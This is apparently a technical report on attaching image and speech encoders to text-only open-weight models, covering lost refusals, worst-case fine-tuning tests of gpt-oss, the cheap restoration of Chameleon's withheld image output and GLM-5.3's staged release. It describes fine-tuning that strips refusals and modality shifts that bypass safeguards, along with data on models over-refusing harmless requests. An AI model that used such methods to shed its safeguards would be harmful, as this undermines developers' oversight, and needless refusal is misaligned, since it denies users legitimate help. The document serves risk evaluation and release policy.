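On requests with ordinary photographs, the penalty lowered a LLaVA model's rate of unsafe answers from 68.3 to 52.0 per cent. The underlying text model, Vicuna, gave unsafe answers to 26.1 per cent of the same requests, so the penalty closed about two fifths of the difference between the two models. Across all seven tests, it closed only about 15 per cent of the difference. The gap is probably a cause of the lost refusals, but not the main one in every test.

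For grafts, the most important finding is that the gap appeared during training of the connector alone. It persisted when training extended to the language model. A builder who never trains the language model will therefore have the gap too, and could use the same penalty to reduce it. MiniGPT-4, one of the early frozen-model systems, gave unsafe answers to 54.4 per cent of requests with images, and the penalty cut this to 30.1 per cent. But Yang and colleagues give no text-only rate for MiniGPT-4, and they don't say whether its language model stayed frozen in the final stage.

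The GLM-5.2 graft has a gap of this kind. Lee and colleagues at Baseten compared each image vector at the input with every row of the embedding table. The cosine similarity to the closest row averaged 0.059, barely above the 0.057 for random vectors. By layer 12, the cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector is 0.46, but the two groups remain largely separate even in the last layer.

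Refusals learned from text can still apply to inputs that a model represents in a separate region. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) examined three recent vision models: Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5. It used text alone to calculate the direction in which a model's internal vectors move when the model refuses. Strengthening this direction made the models refuse harmful requests with images more often, but they also began to refuse harmless ones. Text and images apparently share some of the mechanism behind refusals. These models had learned from images, which may have helped create the overlap.

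### The same request with and without a blank image

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models by sending each request twice, once as text alone and once with the same blank image attached. Some requests were harmful, and others were harmless questions on sensitive topics such as privacy or self-harm. Each cell below gives the percentage without the image and then with it. Only the changes within a row are comparable.

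| Model | Harmful requests answered | Sensitive but harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 → 0 | 12 → 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 1 | 12 → 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 5 | 11 → 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 → 13 | 16 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 → 7 | 38 → 37 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 → 2 | 48 → 55 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48 → 81 | 4 → 2 |

Three of the four commercial models became much more cautious, while Pixtral-12B, an open-weight model, answered far more harmful requests. The remaining models changed little. With a blank image attached, the open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B also refused sensitive but harmless requests more often, by about 30 percentage points, so the difference isn't simply between commercial and open models.

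Refusals therefore don't always weaken when an image is present, although the LLaVA results alone would suggest that they do. The added caution may come from safety training that included requests with images, from which these models learned to treat an attachment as a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues couldn't look inside the commercial models to check. If this explanation is right, a graft of a text-only model won't show the same caution, because its language model never had such training. It could still behave like the models that hardly changed, or like Pixtral.

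### Frozen language models and speech

The best evidence on frozen language models comes from audio. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 520 harmful requests as text and as synthetic speech in six tones of voice. They counted answers without a recognisable refusal, then had GPT-4o judge which answers were harmful. The speech figures are averages over the six tones.

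| Model | No refusal, text (%) | No refusal, speech (%) | Harmful answer, text (%) | Harmful answer, speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| SALMONN 7B | 19.8 | 87.0 | 23.7 | 28.1 |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.4 | 75.2 | 48.5 | 73.6 |

DeSTA2.5-Audio keeps its language model frozen, and the model still refused harmful requests when they were spoken. But the model also receives a transcript of the recording, so the harmful words reach it as ordinary text. The result is therefore better evidence about adding speech recognition than about adding a connector.

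SALMONN 7B stopped refusing almost entirely when the requests were spoken, yet its rate of harmful answers rose by less than five percentage points. Most of the additional answers were apparently irrelevant or useless. A model that processes its new input badly could therefore look dangerous if judged by refusals but safe if judged by harmful answers. Judged by harmful answers, six of the ten models did worse with speech and four did better. Feng and colleagues don't say which of the ten had retrained language models, so their results can't separate the effect of retraining from that of speech.

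Ultravox is a closer match to the image grafts, because its frozen language model receives no transcript. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) tested six audio models on harmful requests in synthetic speech. Ultravox 0.4.1, built on Llama 3.1 8B, refused 83 per cent of the requests, DeSTA2.5-Audio refused 87 per cent, and Mistral's Voxtral refused 60 per cent. Foo and Lee excluded LLaMA-Omni from their main analysis because it refused almost nothing.

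The 83 per cent figure shows that a frozen model can still refuse requests that reach it through a connector. It doesn't show how many refusals are lost that way, because Foo and Lee don't report how often Llama refuses the same requests as text.

They also investigated which part of an audio model its refusals depend on. In all five models they analysed, refusals depended mainly on the middle and later layers of the language model, and the parts of the audio interface they tested had little effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a refusal direction calculated from written requests worked almost as well for spoken ones. If the same holds for images, the distance between image and text vectors at the input may matter less than it seems, because GLM-5.2's image vectors move much closer to text by the middle layers.

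Speech is an easier case than images, though, because a photograph has no equivalent of a transcript. The recordings were word-for-word readings of written requests, and Foo and Lee point out that a model may in effect transcribe them internally. Ultravox's training also uses the model's responses to transcripts as targets, which should carry refusals over to speech.

Refusal rates for plain spoken requests have also become fairly high. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that every open model refused more than 91 per cent of them. It also finds that safeguards which work in text carry over only partly to speech.

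### Testing the GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek grafts

Neither Baseten's paper on its GLM grafts nor umans-ai's model card for its DeepSeek graft reports any test of refusals.

Training Baseten's connectors on immediate answers made models skip their reasoning. It could also make them less likely to refuse, since a refusal also departs from answering immediately.

A builder could try training refusals into the connector. Lee and colleagues warn that a stronger prompt could override them, much as a prompt restored most of the larger models' reasoning. A safety instruction in the prompt or a separate filter on the answers would be easier to add, but a user who runs the weights can remove either.

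A paired test would settle most of the question for GLM-5.2. The tester would give identically worded harmful requests to four setups.

| Setup | What a difference from the row above would mean |
|---|---|
| Original GLM-5.2, text only | – |
| Graft, text only | The software around the model has changed its answers |
| Graft, with a blank image | The mere presence of image vectors affects refusals |
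| Graft, with an unrelated photograph | The content of an image matters even when it has no bearing on the request |

The wording has to stay identical, including any instructions to the model. Zhang and colleagues found that mentioning an attached file in the instructions, when nothing was attached, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals of harmless requests from 24 to 40 per cent. A second set of requests should depend on a picture, so that the tester can compare the graft's answers when it is given the picture with its answers when it is given a written description. Every setup should include harmless requests to reveal excessive caution. SALMONN 7B illustrates why judges should record both whether the model refused and whether its answer was harmful.

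Because every request appears in each setup, the analysis can ignore those with the same outcome in both. Let $b$ be the number of requests that the model refused without an image and answered with one, and $c$ the number that went the other way. If the image made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed would be

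$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

For Pixtral-12B, responses to 37 of 100 requests changed towards harmful answers and 4 changed away from them. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about one in ten million. Detecting smaller effects takes more requests. With 100 requests, five changes in one direction and none in the other give $p = 0.06$, which is inconclusive. With 500 requests, even a change of two percentage points could be clear, since ten changes in one direction and none in the other give $p = 0.002$.

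The test would cost roughly $170. Running 500 requests in four setups, with answers of 1,000 tokens, would generate two million tokens. At 80 tokens per second, the speed of the full-precision *GLM-5.2-VL*, this would take about seven hours on eight processors at $3 an hour each. Adding harmless requests or allowing longer reasoning would raise the cost, but processing several requests at once would reduce it. The test also works for speech, with a spoken request replacing the image and its transcript serving as the comparison. Ultravox 0.7, which uses a frozen GLM 4.6, would be a good candidate.

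## Which capability evaluations of the base model still hold

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, not what it is willing to do. The result depends on the model's weights, the inputs and tools the tester provides, and how hard the tester tries to get a good performance. A high score is good evidence of an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence of its absence, because a better prompt or more training might have raised it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

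Attaching an encoder to a frozen language model changes what inputs the model can take but leaves its weights the same. The table applies this to gpt-oss-120b, a text-only model with 117 billion parameters that OpenAI released in August 2025. The test results and the conclusion about laboratory work come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test or conclusion | Does it hold for a frozen image graft? |
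|---|---|
| Written science questions (80.1 per cent on GPQA) | Yes, for prompts that contain only text |
| Hacking exercises in a text terminal | Yes, if the model uses only the terminal |
| Virology questions that need a picture | Unknown, since the model could not receive pictures |
| Operating a program through its screen | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Limited use in laboratory work that depends on seeing | It may change, because the missing input was the reason for it |

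An image in the prompt can also affect how well a model answers a written question. Baseten's July connector made GLM-5.2 skip its reasoning, which would probably lower its score on a hard question that came with a picture. If the builder retrains the language model, testers have to repeat even the text-only evaluations. DeepSeek's further training for its vision model changed some text scores by more than five points.

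### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, malicious fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields and then measured how capable it had become. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a model that an attacker can retrain.

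The assumed adversary has technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train an existing one much further. To simulate this adversary, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training software on a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b.

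They first removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web while reasoning and to answer questions from public and internal collections. The table compares the resulting model with human experts and with the main baseline, OpenAI's closed model o3.

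| Biology test | Expert score (%) | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20 | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | 80 | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | Below both |

On Gryphon Free Response, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. A tester who relied on that score would have mistaken the refusals for a lack of ability. SecureBio helped run four more biology tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

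For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a program or system to get a hidden piece of text. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

On professional-level challenges, the improvement from this training was within the margin of error, and OpenAI puts the fine-tuned model three percentage points below o3. No model solved any of five larger exercises in simulated networks without help. Most failures happened because the model misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. Repeated sampling and other ways of improving its performance added at most four points.

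OpenAI's internal rules define a "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. OpenAI had placed o3 below that level, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach it in either field. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of these scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little to the biology capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

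The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look riskier than it was, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the others. Their estimate of gpt-oss's absolute capability may be too low, since they had limited training data and used simple tools. They acknowledge both problems.

### The virology test without pictures

Neither the study nor the model card discusses adding image input to gpt-oss. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang for advice on the study, and they made 22 recommendations. None of the recommendations the model card describes involves attaching an encoder.

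This gap is notable because OpenAI writes in the same card that testing should cover a reasonable range of feasible modifications. OpenAI also counts the text-only design as a limit on the model's usefulness in laboratory work that depends on seeing, but that limit applies only until someone adds a vision encoder.

The clearest example is the Virology Troubleshooting test, whose original version includes laboratory images. Wallace and colleagues explain in an appendix that they gave all models only the 101 questions that don't require images, because gpt-oss couldn't accept any. The model card's main text describes 350 questions in a "multimodal setting", but its appendix says that OpenAI ran text-only versions and mentions a final set of 322 questions. If the 101 questions come from that final set, Wallace and colleagues left out 221, or 69 per cent.

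The study was meant to estimate what a well-funded adversary could turn gpt-oss into, but it left out the image questions, which made sense only for measuring the model as released. At the price reported for a480's DeepSeek graft, about $2,000, a connector would use 0.2 per cent of a million-dollar budget.

In August 2025 there was less reason to expect a connector alone to work well on a large model, because early systems with frozen language models had scored poorly. However, retraining the language model together with a connector had been standard practice since LLaVA in 2023, and the assumed adversary could have done that.

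### Vision versions of gpt-oss

The first prominent vision version of gpt-oss appeared in the same month as gpt-oss itself. The Shanghai AI Laboratory released a family of vision models, including one built on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *InternVL3.5* that this model scored 72.6 per cent on MMMU. They trained all of the language model's parameters instead of keeping them frozen.

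In September, Chou, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared this gpt-oss model with its sister model, which uses Qwen3, in *Well Formed Ill Grounded*. The gpt-oss version did worse. They also published worked reasoning examples that others could use to train vision versions of gpt-oss.

Individual developers built versions with far fewer resources.

| Version | Language model | What the builder trained | MMMU (%) |
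|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | gpt-oss-20b | All parameters | 72.6 |
| Kaufmann | gpt-oss-20b | Connector and adapters in the language model | – |
| *gpt-oss-vl-exp* | gpt-oss-20b | Connector, then adapters in the language model | – |
| autotrust | gpt-oss-120b | Connector | 43.7 |

Kaufmann, in *GPT-OSS-20B-Vision*, describes a week of work on one DGX Spark. The resulting preview recognises objects and scenes but can't count accurately or read fine print. Kaufmann estimated that finishing versions for both sizes of gpt-oss would cost about $3,000 in computing.

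Training the connector alone on gpt-oss-20b produced incoherent output, and Kaufmann concluded that this method fails on every mixture-of-experts model because the router can't handle image vectors. The grafts of GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra disprove that general claim, and even on gpt-oss-20b, Kaufmann's set-up may have caused the failure. The builder of *gpt-oss-vl-exp* also began by training only a connector, of 16.5 million parameters, and added small trained parts to the language model in a second stage. No score is available for the first stage, so this project doesn't settle whether Kaufmann's set-up was the cause.

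autotrust's *vision-gpt-oss-120b* is the closest match to OpenAI's study, because it adds image input to the larger model and keeps the language model frozen. It was online by late July 2026, less than a year after the release. Its connector maps 5,376 numbers to 8,192 and then to 2,880, which takes about 68 million parameters. The card gives a score of 97.5 per cent on part of the programming test HumanEval as evidence that the model kept its text abilities. It reports no blind control for MMMU, so nobody can tell how much of the 43.7 per cent depends on the images.

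The InternVL3.5 version scores 29 points higher than autotrust's graft, although its language model is less than a fifth of the size. Different test settings and better reasoning about the question text may explain part of the difference. Even so, a pre-release test that used only a quickly trained connector could badly underestimate what a well-funded builder would achieve.

Training the whole model is also within the budget that OpenAI assumed. The two main training stages for InternVL3.5 used about 250 billion and 130 billion tokens. With gpt-oss-20b's 3.6 billion active parameters and six operations per parameter and token, this comes to

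$$6 \times 3.6 \times 10^{9} \times 3.8 \times 10^{11} \approx 8.2 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. At a tenth of an H200's top speed, that takes about 23,000 processor-hours, or roughly $70,000 at $3 an hour. For gpt-oss-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, the figure would be about $100,000. These estimates leave out the encoder, the later reinforcement learning, the data and the staff.

### The method since 2025

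Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. They pointed to two newer toolkits that test models under several kinds of modification, but neither covers all the methods attackers could use.

In a November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues called worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open-weight release. Z.ai, which developed the most prominent grafted model, co-authored the framework and so now endorses the method. Under the framework, developers should also test again after a material change to a model's architecture or tools, instead of relying on earlier results.

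An added encoder is such a change, but neither publication lists it among the modifications to test. The lists cover fine-tuning, compression, merging with other models, removing parts and several other methods. Most of these change or copy the language model's weights. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, as a frozen graft does, but it alters the model's internal vectors while the model runs and doesn't add a new kind of input.

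The 2025 point of comparison, o3, is also out of date. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology before it released gpt-oss. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had reached "Critical", a higher level, in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step. A score below o3 is therefore weak evidence of how far an open model is from the strongest models of late 2026, but it remains a useful record of what gpt-oss could do.

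### When reading a screen is the missing step

Suppose a company asks an assistant to correct an address in an old customer database that people can operate only through its screen. The assistant has to understand the request, find the right buttons and fields, and check the result. If the steps succeed independently of one another, the chance of completing the task is

$$P = p_{\text{understand}} \times p_{\text{click}}^{\,n} \times p_{\text{check}},$$

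where $n$ is the number of clicks. A model that can't see the screen has to guess where to click. A button of 100 by 40 pixels covers about 0.2 per cent of a standard screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so $P$ is practically zero however well the model does everything else.

The original gpt-oss-120b can do similar work when it can act through text commands. It completed 67.8 per cent of the tasks in Tau-Bench Retail, which simulates customer service. If testers had given it the same tasks through a screen, it would have failed nearly all of them, and they might have concluded that it was bad at customer service.

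Published scores show how much a model with image input could improve on guessing. Wang and colleagues tested the sister model built on Qwen3, which has 30 billion parameters, on finding named elements of a screen. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time on ScreenSpot and 42.4 per cent on the harder OSWorld-G. Five clicks in a row would then succeed with a probability of

$$0.866^5 \approx 0.49 \quad \text{or} \quad 0.424^5 \approx 0.014.$$

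On simple screens, the assistant would make all the clicks correctly about half the time, and its ability to understand and check would start to matter. On hard screens, it would still almost always fail. A real assistant could notice a wrong click and try again, so both success rates are probably too low for a capable model.

No published test compares the same gpt-oss model on screen tasks with and without images. The nearest comparison is DeepSeek's, in which image input and further training together added about ten points on ApexBench. Results for frozen grafts are less encouraging. Images barely improved GLM-5.2's ability to locate objects, and 0xSero's unfinished graft clicked no better than at random.

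Attaching an encoder may therefore not supply the missing step. But perception can improve quickly, as GLM-5.2's did when Baseten trained the connector further on locating objects.

### Perception without expertise

There is a good argument that text tests already cover most of the danger. A connector teaches the language model no chemistry or computer security, so the original testers could measure whatever it knows about these subjects. Someone who has only the text model can also type a description of what they see.

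Some of the gpt-oss results support this argument. The simulated network exercises could be done entirely in a terminal, and the model failed them because it planned badly and misused its tools, so an encoder would not have helped. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench supply the necessary information in writing, so a lack of image input can't explain why gpt-oss scored below the experts. Written descriptions can also replace much of what an image provides, as they did for GPT-4o on exam pictures.

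A useful description of an image requires someone who knows which details matter. OpenAI's biology threshold concerns novices, who are the least likely to know which ones do. A vision model can write the description for them, but then the tester has to include a vision model in the evaluation. Wallace and colleagues say they didn't try combinations with other language models.

A graft can also add some knowledge. When Baseten's graft recognised Stephen Hawking, the encoder probably supplied the link between face and name. Specialised encoders can contribute more. ChatNT's answers about DNA, for example, depended on what its encoder extracted from the sequence. Testing the language model on written questions could not have measured that ability.

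A language model can also use information it never learned if a user supplies it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that had learned nothing about a dangerous subject could still answer questions about it when the prompt included a text with the answer. An image encoder lets users supply information as images too. This adds little for a page of text, because ordinary software can convert a scan to text, but it may add more for diagrams and photographs.

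Text tests therefore give a reasonable bound on tasks for which someone can write down all the necessary information, but a poor one on tasks that depend on details people wouldn't think to describe or couldn't easily put into words. Testers can estimate which kind of task they have without attaching an encoder, by having an expert carefully describe each image and giving the description to the text-only model along with the question. If the model still fails, it probably lacks knowledge or planning ability, and an encoder won't help much. If it succeeds only with the description, it lacked perception.

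The expert describing the picture has to avoid giving away the answer, since deciding what is important in a picture is often most of the task. A description can also leave out details the model could have used, so a failure isn't conclusive.

### A graft test before release

A developer planning to release a text-only model could test for this in five steps:

1. Before any testing, specify the adversary and the inputs that this adversary could add. Zhang proposes fixing six attributes in advance, including technical skill, prior knowledge, money and time, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. For a graft, the plan should also name the encoders that anyone can download.
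2. Attach the most suitable of these encoders and train a connector with the language model frozen. If the assumed adversary could afford it, make a second version in which the language model also learns from images.
3. Remove the refusals from both versions and give them the same worst-case fine-tuning as the text model. Otherwise a refusal could again look like a lack of ability.
4. Run every task that involves an image under the conditions in the table below.
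5. Publish the results together with a list of the modalities they cover.

| Condition | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Text model, question only | What the model knows or can guess from the wording |
| Text model, expert's description | What it could do if perception were no obstacle |
| Graft, image removed | The blind control for the graft |
| Graft, with image | What the encoder and connector contribute at present |

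The score with the expert's description is especially useful because nobody can recall the weights when a better encoder appears. Let $s_{\text{blind}}$, $s_{\text{image}}$ and $s_{\text{text}}$ be the graft's score without the image, its score with the image, and the text model's score with the description. The share of the possible gain that the graft already achieves is roughly

$$r = \frac{s_{\text{image}} - s_{\text{blind}}}{s_{\text{text}} - s_{\text{blind}}}.$$

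Suppose the three scores are 30, 40 and 60 per cent. The graft achieves a third of the possible gain, and better perception could add another 20 points without any change to the language model. The developer should therefore base the release decision on a figure near 60 rather than 40. If the score with descriptions were only 32 per cent, a later encoder would be much less of a concern. The formula is meaningful only when descriptions clearly raise the score, and $r$ could exceed 1 if an excellent encoder supplied details that the expert left out.

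For gpt-oss, the 221 virology questions that OpenAI left out would have been an obvious place to start. A score near 50 per cent on them would have a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with about 10 for the 101 questions OpenAI used. Giving every model the same questions in all conditions would measure the differences between conditions more precisely than that.

Going by the 2026 grafts, computing for the frozen version would probably cost a few thousand dollars. Training the whole model would cost more, perhaps $100,000 for one the size of gpt-oss-120b. Both fit within a budget that already allows for an adversary with a million dollars to spend. Specialists would have to write the expert descriptions and check the answers, and their time may be harder to find than the processors.

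The list of modalities should be specific. "Tested with images" would be misleading for a graft like Baseten's, which can use one picture but hardly benefits from several. It would be more useful to say that the results cover text and single images but not several images, video, sound or sensor readings. An audio graft would need to be tested under the same conditions with recordings, and a plain transcript could not replace the expert's description when tone of voice or background noise matters.

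## Holding back a modality: text-only releases and staged access

A company may release a text-only model to protect sales of another product, to avoid legal trouble, to reduce a danger, or because its vision model was not ready. If someone later grafts vision onto the model, a company that was protecting sales loses some customers, but one that relied on the missing input as a safeguard may find that the graft undermines its decision to release the model at all. Companies often give no reason for leaving an input out, and the omission alone is not evidence of a safety motive.

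| Release | What the developer held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Chameleon, June 2024 | Image output | Remaining risks |
| Meta's Llama 3.2, September 2024 | Rights to the vision models for people and companies in the EU | Unpredictable European regulation |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April 2026 | Image input, until August | None known |
| Z.ai's GLM-5V-Turbo, 2026 | The weights | None known |
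| Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August 2026 | The weights, for two weeks | Ability to find and exploit security flaws |

### Commercial and legal reasons

The most plausible reason for Z.ai to hold back its vision model is commercial. The company published the weights of its text models while selling access to GLM-5V-Turbo, and doesn't appear to have explained the difference. According to *GLM-5V-Turbo*, the vision model works with Z.ai's own tools, which can search the web with a picture or recognise a plant, a place or a person. People can try these tools on the company's chat site but can't download them.

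Z.ai might also have wanted to monitor how people use image input, which it can do only with a hosted model. But TechNode reports that in August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, which accepts images, videos and visual documents. If Z.ai ever thought image input too dangerous for an open model, it gave up that view within about ten weeks of releasing GLM-5.2.

DeepSeek was probably still working on image input when it released V4 Flash, since a vision setting appeared in its app within days. OpenAI considered the lack of image input in gpt-oss a limit on the model's use in laboratory work, but this doesn't show that OpenAI left images out for that reason.

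In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not offer its coming multimodal Llama models in the European Union, citing "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Llama 3.2 followed in September, and its terms withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies with their main office there. They could still use products that others had built on those models, and they could download the text-only models from the same release. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025. All the Llama 4 models accept images, so EU users had no text-only version. Muse Spark Open, Meta's current open-weight model, has its own licence, so the Llama exclusion doesn't automatically apply to it.

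Meta built the Llama 3.2 vision models by adding an image encoder and cross-attention layers to a frozen language model and training the added parts together. A European company could have attached its own encoder to one of the text models, since the exclusion covered only Meta's multimodal models. The exclusion made sense as a way to limit Meta's legal exposure, but it could not have kept European developers from using image input.

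### An output that was already in the weights

In June 2024, Meta published 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Chameleon, a model that handles text and images as a single stream of tokens. These versions accepted both text and images but produced only text. Meta gave a safety reason, saying that risks remained and that it was not releasing the image generation model. Meta had grounds for caution because modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, as Casper and colleagues point out.

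About three weeks later, *ANOLE* (Chern, Su and colleagues, 2024) restored Chameleon's image output. Chameleon represents a picture as 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, and a separate decoder turns them back into a picture. The model scores each image token using a stored vector, as it does for words.

Chern and colleagues froze the rest of the model and retrained only the stored vectors for the image tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version, each has 4,096 numbers, which makes

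$$8{,}192 \times 4{,}096 \approx 33.6 \text{ million}$$

parameters, or about half a per cent of the model. The training took roughly 6,000 images and 30 minutes on eight processors. At $3 per processor-hour, that would cost $12.

So little training could not have taught the model to generate images. The frozen layers must already have been computing which image token should come next, and the retraining made the output layer use that result again. Meta had blocked the last step of image generation, but the weights still contained the ability.

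GLM-5.2's image input, by contrast, relies on a connector to bring in what an encoder learned elsewhere, so no search of Z.ai's original weights would have found it. A developer who withholds an output therefore has to check whether the weights can still produce it, while one who leaves out an input has to consider which encoders other companies have published. The repair that worked for Chameleon would not give GLM-5.2 image output, because GLM-5.2 never learned to predict image tokens.

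### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company wanted time to test the model and strengthen its security controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The table shows results from Z.ai's model card. The last row is the number of tasks solved, out of 869, within a two-hour budget that Z.ai adjusted for each model's speed.

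| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding known flaws (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| ExploitBench, developing exploits (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved | 29 | 105 | 36 |

DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) explains that Z.ai trained the model to find flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. On these figures, GLM-5.3 was well ahead of Kimi K3, so Z.ai couldn't have argued that an equally capable model was already available for download.

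Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, broader access and the API followed, and Z.ai published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. But SiliconANGLE reported around the launch that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could already use the model, and DeepLearning.AI lists subscriptions from $18 a month. The two-week delay therefore applied only to the weights. The partners may have started before 14 August, or they may have worked at the same time as ordinary customers but under different conditions.

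| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, and subscribers can use it |
| 26 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, which accepts images |
| 28 August | Z.ai announces the release of GLM-5.3's weights |
| October | Baseten's researchers describe an image connector for GLM-5.3 |

The 28 August date comes from IT之家. The Italian company noze dates the weights to 25 August in *GLM-5.3* (2026), perhaps because the files appeared on Hugging Face before the announcement.

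A delay can help if the tests lead the developer to change or cancel the release, or if defenders use the hosted model to fix flaws before attackers can download it. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. Software makers commonly get about 90 days to fix a reported flaw before the details become public, so a two-week delay is short. Better refusals have less lasting value because people can modify the model once they download it, and Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how they do so.

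Lee and colleagues at Baseten published their paper on the new connector between five and nine weeks after the weights, but builders could have been quicker. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from later training, so a connector for the older model should at least fit the newer one. It may still need retraining, depending on how much the later training changed the way the model processes its input vectors. If it works without retraining, a builder could have an image connector ready before Z.ai publishes the next set of weights.

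The security results in Z.ai's model card come from programming environments and don't cover images. This gap matters little for the danger that caused the delay, because finding and exploiting flaws in source code rarely requires image input.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published by Tse and colleagues in November 2026, sets out a general procedure for such decisions. It adapts an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, in which many measures work only if the developer can still restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. The new framework covers six stages, from identifying risks to assigning responsibility for them, and concentrates on measures that work before release or without the developer's control.

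To decide how much risk is too much, developers consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where and under what oversight people will use the model.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it.
- **Enabling capability:** what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights by further training.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

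A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should cross it at a lower capability level than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody oversees all its uses. They ask for an overall judgement and give no scale or weights for the four factors, so two careful assessors could reach different results for the same model.

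The result places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model and for versions that others may make from it | Publishes the weights with documentation, then follows their effects through available feedback |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, admits vetted researchers and auditors, limits access to particular uses, or offers an API while it evaluates a release of the weights |
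| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in cyber offence or biological threats | Suspends or postpones the release |

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable release channel, but they don't say which zone it was in. If it was yellow on 14 August, a full release two weeks later would require a reason to reclassify it as green. One possible reason is that testing showed a lower risk than Z.ai had feared. Adding refusals would not be enough, because the green zone also requires the risk to be acceptable in versions without refusals.

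Before release, developers should test what others could do by fine-tuning, steering or editing the model, pruning it (removing parts), quantising it (compressing its weights), distilling it, merging it with other models, or inserting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). They should repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, post-training methods, model architecture, tool use and agent abilities, or release method.

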